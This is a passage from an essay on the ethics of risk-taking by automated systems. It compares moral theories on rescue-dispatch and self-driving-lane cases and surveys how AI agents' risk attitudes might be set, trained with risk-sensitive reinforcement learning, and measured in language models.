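Even then, people don't have equal chances of being in each position, and *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) rejects the assumption that they should reason as if they did. Somebody in a remote area may be much more likely to have an accident alone. If she would be the lone victim in more than a third of such choices, she is more likely to survive under a policy of going to Accident 1. Somebody who would be a passenger rather than the pedestrian in more than three quarters of lane cases is safer if cars stay in their lane. Harsanyi's defenders can answer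 that equal chances are not a prediction but a way to express equal concern for everybody. That is a good moral reason, but it doesn't give the person in the remote area a self-interested reason to agree.

Rawls himself thought that people behind the veil could not assign probabilities and should make the worst position as good as possible. His rule concerns the basic institutions of a society. It would not help a rescue centre decide which accident its team should attend, since somebody dies either way.

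Ordinary people seem to follow the reasoning when someone presents it to them. *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017) reports three experiments in which imagining a veil of ignorance made people more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of several. One case involved an autonomous vehicle. The experiments show that the exercise changes people's judgements, but they don't show that the new judgements are better.

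### Comparing what each person stands to lose

Contractualism, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, asks whether one can justify a principle to each person separately, and it rejects adding up benefits to different people. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, developed a version for risky choices called ex ante ("before the event") contractualism. On this view, each person has a claim whose strength depends on how much an option improves her prospects, and the right option satisfies the strongest individual claim.

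In the rescue case, the victim at Accident 1 gains a 100% chance of living if the team comes to him, while each victim at Accident 2 gains only a 50% chance if the team goes there. The victim at Accident 1 has the strongest claim, so the team should go to him. In the lane case, changing lanes spares the pedestrian a 0.3% risk of death, while staying spares each passenger a 0.1% risk. The pedestrian has the strongest claim, so the car should change lanes.

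The theory therefore supports the choice of Thoma's cautious coordinator but not that of the cautious driver. It also suggests that people who would go to Accident 1 may not be risk averse at all, and may simply think that the lone victim has more to lose. To separate the two motives, suppose there is only one accident, with three victims. One method is certain to save one of them, with chance deciding which, and another has a 50% chance of saving all three. A coordinator who dislikes the risk of saving nobody would use the first method, just as they would go to Accident 1. But each victim has only a 1/3 chance of living under the first method and a 1/2 chance under the second, so all three have a claim to the second. If most people who favour Accident 1 would choose the riskier method here, designers should be wary of treating their original answer as evidence of a risk attitude.

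The obvious objection is that the theory ignores how many people could be saved. If there were a thousand victims at Accident 2 and a 99% chance of saving them all, the lone victim's claim would still be the strongest, and the team would save one person instead of an average of 990. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, connects the theory to a tension in public health between saving the greatest number and saving those most at risk. John finds that the theory fits many people's judgements in such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them, so it might not be a complete ethics of risk.

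Frick replies that justifiability to each person is only part of morality, and that other reasons can outweigh it when enough lives are at stake. This avoids the absurd verdict, but it gives no rule for how many people at Accident 2 are enough, and a designer needs that rule to write the program.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) objects that the theory has consequences most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and argues that they should judge risks ex post, by what actually happens to people. This creates other problems for a fleet. Across 100,000 lane cases, somebody will almost certainly die under either policy, so the heaviest individual loss is one life under both. Comparing only the heaviest losses would therefore give no reason to prefer 200 deaths to 300. It is also hard to justify ordinary traffic ex post, because it is certain to kill somebody for other people's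 convenience. Frick's approach can permit it, because each person may gain more from being able to travel than she loses through a tiny risk of death.

A machine could also divide the chances more evenly by drawing lots. Thoma notes that under expected utility theory, tossing a coin to decide which of two people to harm is no better than simply picking one, although the coin seems fairer. If the rescue centre goes to Accident 1 with probability 1/3 and to Accident 2 otherwise, all four victims have the same 1/3 chance of living. The lottery saves 1.33 people on average, against 1.5 for always going to Accident 2. In the lane case, staying with probability 1/4 gives all three people the same 0.075% risk and raises the expected deaths from 0.002 to 0.00225. The appeal of these lotteries depends on people already being in their places, since behind a veil of ignorance each lottery lowers everyone's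 overall chance of living and nobody would want it.

### A known victim and a policy for strangers

Comparing individual claims gives a different answer when the designer chooses a policy before anyone knows which victim they would be. If everyone is equally likely to be any of the four victims, the risky policy gives each person a better chance of surviving, so everyone's claim favours Accident 2.

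This is the split Thoma found between the user's position and the designer's, except that it involves no risk aversion and does not depend on the number of cases. Even a policy for a single future rescue favours Accident 2, and if a coordinator knew the victims in a hundred separate rescues, the strongest claim in each would still favour Accident 1.

*Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare 2016) defends doing what is best in expectation for everybody, even where some moral theories forbid it. The argument applies to the rescue policy as follows.

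1. If the machine's choice affected only one person, and nobody knew which place she would occupy, it would be fine to give her the better chance by going to Accident 2.
2. The same is true of each of the other three.
3. Acting for each of the four in this way adds up to one action, sending the team to Accident 2. If it is fine to do this for each of them, it is fine to do it for all of them together.

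*Informed consent and the suitcase trolley problem* describes Caspar Hare's best-known case, in which six people are inside suitcases, one on a ledge and five on a track with a trolley approaching. Pushing the suitcase off the ledge kills the person inside but stops the trolley. Nobody knows who is where, so pushing lowers each person's chance of dying from 5/6 to 1/6. Hare argues that all six would tell you to push if you could ask them.

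But their consent depends on their not knowing where they are, and the person on the ledge would surely withdraw hers if she found out. *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* discusses a case by Kacper Kowalczyk with three suitcases. Pushing lowers everybody's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, but people will learn who is in which suitcase before the push is complete. Someone who refuses to kill an identified person for the sake of others will start to push and then stop. The post argues that neither sophisticated choice (never starting) nor resolute choice (carrying on) solves the problem.

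A rescue centre could face a milder version of this. Everybody may welcome a policy of going to Accident 2, but when the calls come in, a coordinator who compares claims will want to go to the lone victim. If coordinators always did so, the policy would never take effect and everyone would be back to a 1/4 chance. A machine can keep to the policy, and its designer can tell the lone victim that the policy gave him a better chance too, provided that he really might have been one of the three. The rescue is also easier to defend than the push, because the team doesn't kill the person it fails to reach.

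It is harder to say what counts as not knowing who somebody is. Mahtani (2017) points out in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe her. Suppose Ann is one of the four victims, and the dispatcher knows their locations but not their names. Described as "Ann", she has a better chance if the team goes to Accident 2. But she may also be "the victim at Accident 1", who will certainly die if the team goes to Accident 2. Unless we limit which descriptions are acceptable, we get inconsistent results when we judge whether an option is better for everybody.

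In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani favours revising the principle so that, roughly, an option is better for everybody only if it is better under every acceptable description. If "the victim at Accident 1" is an acceptable description, going to Accident 2 is not better for everybody, and Hare's argument does not apply once the accidents have happened. If only names are acceptable, the verdict could change from Accident 2 to Accident 1 as soon as the machine read a caller's name, even though the name does not affect anyone's chance of rescue. A designer could then get either answer by choosing what the machine may read.

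### Buchak's default of caution

Another approach is to give the machine the attitude to risk that people should have when they choose for strangers. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) describes an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. A person could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but Buchak thinks you should give the acquaintance ice unless you know that he would take the risk of heat. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you should use heat.

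Under the resulting Risk Principle, if you know a person's attitude to risk, you should choose as they would. If you don't, you should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. When you buy ice cream for somebody, you may guess at their taste, and it helps to know that most people prefer chocolate to vanilla. But according to Buchak, knowing that most people would take a risk does not entitle you to take it for someone who might belong to a sizeable minority that would not.

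Buchak's justification starts from the complaints people could make afterwards. The chooser owes an explanation whenever a different choice would have turned out better, and owes a stronger one to a person who ends up badly off. This supports giving bad results extra weight, but not looking only at the worst one, because somebody who missed a large benefit can also complain.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that the most cautious reasonable attitude gives the worse half of the possible results about five times as much weight as the better half, which means r(0.5) = 1/6. Applied to the number of people saved, this attitude makes Accident 2 worth 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 lives, so the team should go to Accident 1. With a power function that fits this limit, r(p) = p^2.585, always going to Accident 2 becomes the better policy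 once there are at least five rescues. Under the same function, the car should change lanes. It should stay only if a much greater fear of unlikely disasters is also reasonable, and the limit on r(0.5) is not enough to determine whether it is.

Another objection, besides the complaint that too much caution can also harm people, is that this caution is not the victims' own. Buchak states the principle for choices that affect one individual. No victim at Accident 2 would reject a 50% chance of living as too risky when the alternative is certain death. The machine reaches the verdict for Accident 1 only by adding the victims' lives together and being cautious about the total, which no individual victim has at stake.

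Buchak does apply the default to whole societies, by giving it to everyone behind the veil. The resulting principle gives some weight to everybody's interests, but more to those of people who are worse off. Buchak argues that this respects the difference between one life and many, because each person may choose her own attitude to risk while society must use a single, cautious one. It would also explain why people accept risk in their own lives more readily than inequality between people. In a study by Eric Nord, participants weighted the interests of the worst-off about five times as heavily as those of the best-off, but most were far less cautious about risks to themselves. This result is suggestive, but the study concerned how to distribute health benefits, not how to take risks for strangers.

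Jacob Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), objects that when the distributions are themselves uncertain, the method can recommend options that everyone affected would reject, and options that are sure to produce a worse distribution. The second can happen when r(p) = p². Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people get 0 and 40 units of well-being or 10 each, and the alternative gives each person 9 for certain. By Buchak's weighting, both of the coin toss's possible distributions are worth 10 and the alternative is worth 9, so the coin toss is sure to produce the better distribution. But for somebody behind the veil, the coin toss means a 1/4 chance of 0, a 1/2 chance of 10 and a 1/4 chance of 40, which is worth only 7.5, so she chooses the certain 9.

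Buchak's 2017 argument assumes no risk about the distribution itself, so it doesn't strictly recommend the worse option here. But that assumption also excludes the rescue and lane cases, where the difficulty comes entirely from that risk.

### Respecting many people's attitudes at once

A machine can extend respect for risk attitudes from one person to a group in two ways. It can add up everyone's benefits in each possible outcome and then apply r to the total, or it can apply r to each person's own prospects and then add up the results. The order makes no difference for a risk-neutral chooser. The table shows the results for r(p) = p^2.585 when the number of people is fixed.

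| How the machine applies r | One rescue, places known | 100 rescues, places known | One rescue, places unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the total number saved | Accident 1 (1 against 0.5) | Accident 2 (139 against 100) | Accident 1 (1 against 0.5) |
| To each person's chance of living, then adds | Accident 1 (1 against 0.5) | Accident 1 (100 against 50) | Accident 2 (0.32 against 0.11) |

A machine that is cautious about the total changes its choice when the rescues are repeated, but not according to whether people know their places. If it is instead cautious on behalf of each person, its choice depends on whether people know their places. The long-run argument doesn't change that choice, because a hundred strangers are still separate people, each with a 50% chance.

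Mogensen uses the Allais choices to argue that respect for people's attitudes requires the second order. In the example, one ticket drawn from a hundred decides what two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, receive.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1 million |
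| F | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |

If both have the Allais preferences, both prefer F. F gives Afryea $1 million for certain, and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. Yet on every ticket the two options pay out the same pair of sums, only to different people. A consequentialist, who holds that only the value of outcomes matters, must therefore be indifferent between them. So anyone who thinks we ought to choose F out of respect for what both people want has to reject consequentialism.

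Richard Pettigrew disagrees in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). As Mogensen recounts the reply, we must justify to people the risk function we use, not each choice we make with it. Pettigrew would form a collective function by averaging the functions of everyone affected, with more weight on the cautious. Suppose half of the people at risk are risk neutral and half have r(0.5) = 1/6. An equal average gives r(0.5) = 1/3, which makes Accident 2 worth exactly one life, so with any extra weight on the cautious half, the team would go to Accident 1.

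A designer could carry out this proposal with a survey, which is an advantage. But Mogensen's answer seems right. Every risk function ranks E and F equally, so choosing E cannot show any regard for the attitudes of two people who asked for F.

### People who may never exist

Respecting each person's attitude becomes much harder when a choice affects who will exist. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak extends the cautious default to future people, whose attitudes nobody can know. Pettigrew had used a similar principle to argue that total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should prefer human extinction to a long future that might contain enormous suffering.

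Mogensen objects that a person has no level of well-being in an outcome where she never exists, so her prospects are undefined and a machine cannot add them to anyone else's. The objection doesn't apply to a single rescue or lane change, where everyone at risk already exists, but it could apply to rules that shape where people live and travel for decades, since those rules influence who meets and which children are born.

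One response is to respect the attitudes only of people who will exist whatever happens, but this leaves out most of the people a long-lasting policy affects. Another is to give non-existence a value of zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who never exist could have a level of well-being, any more than they could have a height or weight.

The remaining possibility is to work out each person's prospects assuming that a particular population exists, add them up, and then apply r again to the uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen credits Timothy Luke Williamson with an example that defeats this proposal. In it, three states are equally likely and everybody has r(p) = p².

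| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Never exists under option G, 1 under option H |

H differs from G only in giving Csaba a life worth living in state 3. Under G, each state has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, so G is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the method first values each person's prospects across those two states. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1, worth 0.25. These values total 5.25, so H is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. The method ranks H below G, although H makes nobody worse off and adds a life worth living.

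## Setting the risk attitude of AI agents since 2024

Choosing a risk attitude is simpler for an AI agent that books flights or manages savings than for a policy that affects who will exist, because the agent's user already exists and can say how much risk she wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues examined what a developer should do with that information, in work that OpenAI helped fund.

### Representatives and tools

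Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an agent that serves a user. It can be a representative, which takes the risks its user would take, or an off-the-shelf tool, whose risk attitude the developer sets or limits to get good results. They call the representative a "proxy agent", using "proxy" more narrowly than Thoma does.

Among human professionals, a lawyer speaks for a client, while a travel agent only has to arrange a good trip. Medicine has a similar distinction. Relatives deciding for a patient who cannot communicate can try to choose as the patient would have, or they can choose what is best for the patient, as *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) explains. Even close relatives rarely guess the patient's wishes correctly more than 68% of the time.

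An agent that suits its user should pass three tests, and the two designs try to pass them in different ways.

| Test | Representative | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable outcomes | Does things as the user would do them | Follows best practice and evidence about what works |
| User control | The developer fits the agent to the user | The user chooses from a range of agents |
| Predictability | The user knows herself and the fit is good | The developer publishes each agent's record |

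The tests can conflict, because giving people more control can leave them with a worse outcome. If cautious people picked every investment in their pensions themselves, many would choose the safe one each time and almost certainly retire with less. Financial firms avoid this by offering a few ready-made portfolios. In one firm's illustration for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and to $892,028 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Customers can choose between them, but the firm doesn't offer an all-stock or all-bond portfolio.

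Many designs lie between full deference to the user and full control by the developer. An agent might copy its user's risk attitude except where that attitude is reckless, or start from a default that the user can partly adjust. Clatterbuck and colleagues see considerable strengths in the tool model, partly because they doubt that developers can measure individual attitudes precisely enough to build agents that represent their users well.

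### What developers owe to users and others

A developer who releases an agent knowing that it takes unreasonable risks is reckless, and one who never checks is negligent. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore want developers to test agents with different risk attitudes before release and to publish the results in a form that ordinary users can understand. For a travel agent, developers could report the share of flights missed, the average wait at the airport and the distribution of costs. After a bad outcome, the agent could tell the user how likely it had been and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions that way. A gamble that pays off may still harm her if she dislikes risk in itself, as in Thoma's example of the two treatments.

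Developers also have duties to people who never chose the agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a user who is very cautious about being late, and whose car therefore drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. The car reduces the risk of lateness by endangering lives, so an instruction to be cautious must specify which risks to avoid. Many risk-taking agents in one market could also push up prices and force cautious people to take risks they dislike to compete. Clatterbuck and colleagues would therefore limit the risk attitudes that users can choose.

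### How the two models differ from Thoma's two levels

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish representatives from tools to ask who should set the risk attitude and why. Thoma distinguishes the positions of low-level and high-level agents to ask which choices the designer should consider together. The distinctions differ, even though a representative looks like a machine built from a low-level agent's position, and a tool looks like one built from a high-level agent's.

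A savings agent could represent its user faithfully and still be nearly risk neutral about each small investment, because her caution may concern her wealth at retirement. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a financial adviser must sometimes decide whether to defer to a client's short-term or long-term attitude. Conversely, a developer could sell a very cautious travel tool to a million people. If they chose it knowing its record, the sale is acceptable under the tool model. A high-level agent considering all million journeys together might object that the customers were losing far more time in airports than they saved by catching their flights.

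The people at risk also differ. Most of the examples in the 2024 work concern users who bear the results themselves, and giving them a choice of tools seems a good solution. Thoma's lane case endangers only people outside the machine, who don't get to choose a tool.

### Measuring a user's attitude

An AI agent that represents a user needs a measurement of that user's attitude to risk. Economists usually get one by asking people to choose between lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers against using such answers as training data, although doing so would be easy.

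Imaginary choices are a poor guide to real ones. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people were more cautious when they would actually receive the money. Their caution also increased with the stakes when payoffs were real, but hardly changed when payoffs were imaginary. Different methods of measuring risk attitudes also give different answers. People are much more cautious when selling lotteries than when buying them, and even the ranking of participants from most to least cautious changes with the method.

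Real behaviour is better evidence. An investment agent with access to its user's trading history could draw on the same kind of decisions it will have to make, without relying on her memory. It might still misread the history, which wouldn't show the alternatives she had considered.

A survey of about 22,000 people in Germany by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues also found that answers to a simple, general question about willingness to take risks were a fairly reliable guide to people's overall attitude. A single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation in people's reported attitudes across areas such as health, driving and money. But in a later review, Holt and Laury found little sign that choices between lotteries could explain the risks people say they take in ordinary life.

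Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with the general question about risk, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and using the answer to assign the user to one of five classes. An AI travel agent might send users to the airport six hours before an international flight if they answer 0 or 1, three hours before if they answer 4 to 6, and one hour before if they answer 9 or 10. It could then learn from feedback, but only within the same area, so that a user's boldness about travel doesn't lead to bold medical decisions. This seems a sensible way to set a default, though the hours are only an illustration.

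Even a perfect record of somebody's behaviour might not reveal how she would want an agent to handle a long series of choices. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) tested whether people consider decisions one at a time or together. Its best estimates were that 67–78% of participants considered them one at a time and 3–28% considered them together. An agent that imitates people who consider decisions one at a time will probably copy that habit along with their caution. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) shows that the two approaches lead to the same choices for someone who is risk neutral or has constant absolute risk aversion.

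### Each step, each task or the total

For everybody else, a developer has to decide whether the risk measure applies to each step of a task, each whole task or the total over many tasks. This choice largely determines whether the machine follows Thoma's low-level or high-level reasoning, no matter who chose the measure.

If a machine applies r(p) = p² to each rescue separately, going to Accident 2 in the original example is worth only 0.75 lives. The machine therefore chooses to save one life for certain at Accident 1, however many rescues it handles.

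Now apply the same function to batches of three rescues. If the team always goes to Accident 2, the chance of at least one success is 7/8, of at least two 1/2, and of three 1/8. Each success adds three lives, so the batch is worth

3 × [(7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)²] = 3 × 66/64 ≈ 3.09 lives

This is better than saving three lives for certain, so the machine takes the risk in all three cases. Taking it in only one case would be worth 2.75 lives, and taking it in two would be worth about 2.88, both less than playing safe throughout. The table shows what happens over 12 rescues.

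| What r(p) = p² applies to | Value of always going to Accident 2 | Value of always going to Accident 1 | Where the team goes | Average number saved over 12 rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rescue | 0.75 | 1 | Accident 1 | 12 |
| Batches of two | 1.88 | 2 | Accident 1 | 12 |
| Batches of three | 3.09 | 3 | Accident 2 | 18 |
| All 12 together | 15.10 | 12 | Accident 2 | 18 |

The size of a batch can be arbitrary. If a batch were a day's calls, the team would go to Accident 2 on days with three such calls and to Accident 1 on days with two. It would be hard to explain to the people waiting for help why the number of other emergencies that day should matter.

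The same problem arises within a single task. Suppose the three people at Accident 2 need separate rescues, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Applying r(p) = p² to each person gives the three attempts a total value of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 lives, so the team goes to Accident 1. Applying it to the accident as a whole gives 66/64 ≈ 1.03 lives, so the team goes to Accident 2.

### Training that penalises bad results

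Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to raise its average total reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a measure that gives bad results more weight. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in a fixed share of the worst cases, such as the worst half. To train a rescue machine with CVaR, a developer could simulate many series of rescues and reward the machine for the average number of people saved in the half with the fewest survivors.

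Here too the developer has to choose between a static measure and a nested one, which engineers also call dynamic. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that a dynamic CVaR assumes bad luck at every step. If CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes, the dynamic measure values every trip to Accident 2 at zero lives, but always going there scores better under the static measure once a series contains at least six rescues.

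*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) describes dynamic risk measures as more short-sighted and harder to estimate than static ones, and adds that people usually care more about the risk of the whole process. Static measures are therefore more common in finance and medicine.

Their drawback is again that a later step may reverse the plan. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) reports that practitioners often apply a static measure to the remaining costs and recalculate as new information arrives. A rescue machine with r(p) = p² and three rescues ahead would do badly with this method.

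1. With three rescues left, the best plan starts at Accident 2, so the team goes there.
2. With two left, the result of the first is a fixed number of lives that makes no difference to the comparison. No plan for the remaining two is worth more than a certain two lives, so the team goes to Accident 1.
3. With one left, the team goes to Accident 1 again.

The machine ends up gambling once and then making two safe rescues. By its own measure at the start, this policy is worth 2.75 lives, less than always playing safe (3) or always taking the risk (3.09). Stefánsson's sophisticated chooser at least foresees that she will refuse the later gambles, so she plays safe from the beginning.

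Replanning can also lead a program to take more risk. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) cites an investment problem in which a static risk measure leads a risk-averse investor to act as if risk neutral partway through.

A dynamic measure prevents these reversals, but under it, with r(p) = p², the team goes to Accident 1 every time. A developer who wants the benefit of repetition therefore needs a fixed policy, which also avoids Stefánsson's tragedy.

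This is especially relevant to agents built on language models, which may handle each case in a separate conversation. Such an agent can't take account of the total outcome across cases unless the developer supplies it. It may be simpler to work out the best policy for the whole series beforehand and give the agent the resulting rule, such as "go to Accident 2 in cases like this", than to give the agent a risk attitude and hope that it applies that attitude to the series rather than to each case.

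### How cautious language models are

Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount. The tokens had no stated use. The researchers raised the guaranteed amount one token at a time and estimated where each model switched to it. A model that always takes the option with the higher expected value switches at about 9.5 tokens, because it prefers the gamble to 9 tokens, and a lower switching point means more caution. The researchers then told the models to choose for a person or another AI system by estimating what that person or system would prefer.

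| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
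| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

Five of the nine models clearly varied how much risk they took depending on who would receive the tokens, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 gave up about a fifth of the expected value in that case. The other four models took nearly the same risks regardless of the recipient.

Even the cautious models were less risk-averse than Thoma's coordinator. If every token counts equally, Kimi K3's score of 7.76 corresponds to r(0.5) = 0.39. With the same r, Accident 2 would be worth about 1.16 lives, so the team would go there. The team would go to Accident 1 only if the score were below 6.67. The comparison is rough, because a model might treat lives differently from tokens.

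Models can misjudge how cautious people are. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini stand in for survey respondents, and both models were more risk averse than the respondents. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason for an agent to ask about its user's risk attitude when it can, rather than guess.

Caution also increased with the stakes. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised a gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value that Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 10% to 24%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's share rose from zero to about 8%. A fund manager who tested an agent with a small sum would therefore learn little about how it would handle the whole fund.

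Realistic descriptions affected some models much more than others. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in 6 of 13 scenarios, while most other models were close to risk neutral. In one scenario, a teachers' pension fund could take a certain return of about 6% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 chose the certain return. It explained that a shortfall would hurt pensioners more than a surplus would help them, and that they had not consented to the gamble. The first reason is about the diminishing value of money and the second is about consent, so neither is pure risk aversion. The explanation may not reflect what produced the choice.

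The way a question is presented can also affect the answer. Opus 5's switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the choices together or one at a time, while three other leading models hardly changed. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often didn't answer. In a scenario about its own autonomy, a safety filter blocked 89% of attempts when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option came first. A blocked answer doesn't show a preference for the safe option, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would weigh risks.

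### Whether models respond to repetition

Mikaelson and colleagues presented each choice on its own, with no hint of future rounds, so their results don't show how models treat a series. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested repetition in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, using 28 models and the St Petersburg game. In this game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss and doubles with every additional toss. The expected prize is infinite, but people usually offer only a few dollars to play.

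Most models also made modest offers for a single game, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on the settings. The researchers then gave them $10,000 and 100 games, all at the same price. Between 13 and 15 of the 28 models offered $100 per game, the most they could afford. Anyone who paid that much would have less than a 2% chance of getting the money back.

The high offers may have little to do with the number of games, because the prompt that introduced repetition also introduced a budget. When the researchers mentioned the player's wealth without any repetition, 13 models offered nearly all of it for a single game. The St Petersburg game is also a poor test of the long-run argument, because its average prize depends on extremely rare wins. A better test would offer models Thoma's rescue or Samuelson's bet once and then a hundred times, with no other change.

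Huang and colleagues also asked models to answer as a farm produce sorter, a nurse and a computer systems manager, whose typical incomes differ widely. Only four to six of the 28 models made offers that rose steadily with income.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), models chose in each round between stopping and three gambles that all lost money on average. They normally preferred the gamble with the smallest spread of outcomes. When they could set their own target balance and stopping point, they chose the gamble with the largest spread more often, 38% of the time, possibly because a target makes a large win more attractive to a player who is behind. A developer who asks an agent to watch a running total should therefore check that it doesn't start chasing losses.

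Direct instructions can change a model's attitude to risk. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gave each agent, built on Llama 3.3, one of eight personas with a stated attitude to risk. The agents spent 120 rounds choosing between locations where larger rewards came with a higher chance of a predator attack. Their willingness to take risks rose steadily from the most cautious persona to the boldest. This supports turning a user's self-report into an instruction, at least for one model and one task.

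Measurements like these show what models do but not what their developers intended. Mikaelson and colleagues could not say which training methods had made most leading models so neutral, or why Opus 5 was different. To make their intentions clear, developers would have to specify more than a degree of caution. For the rescue machine, they would also need to state whether caution applies to each dispatch or to a year's total, and whether a local authority may change it.
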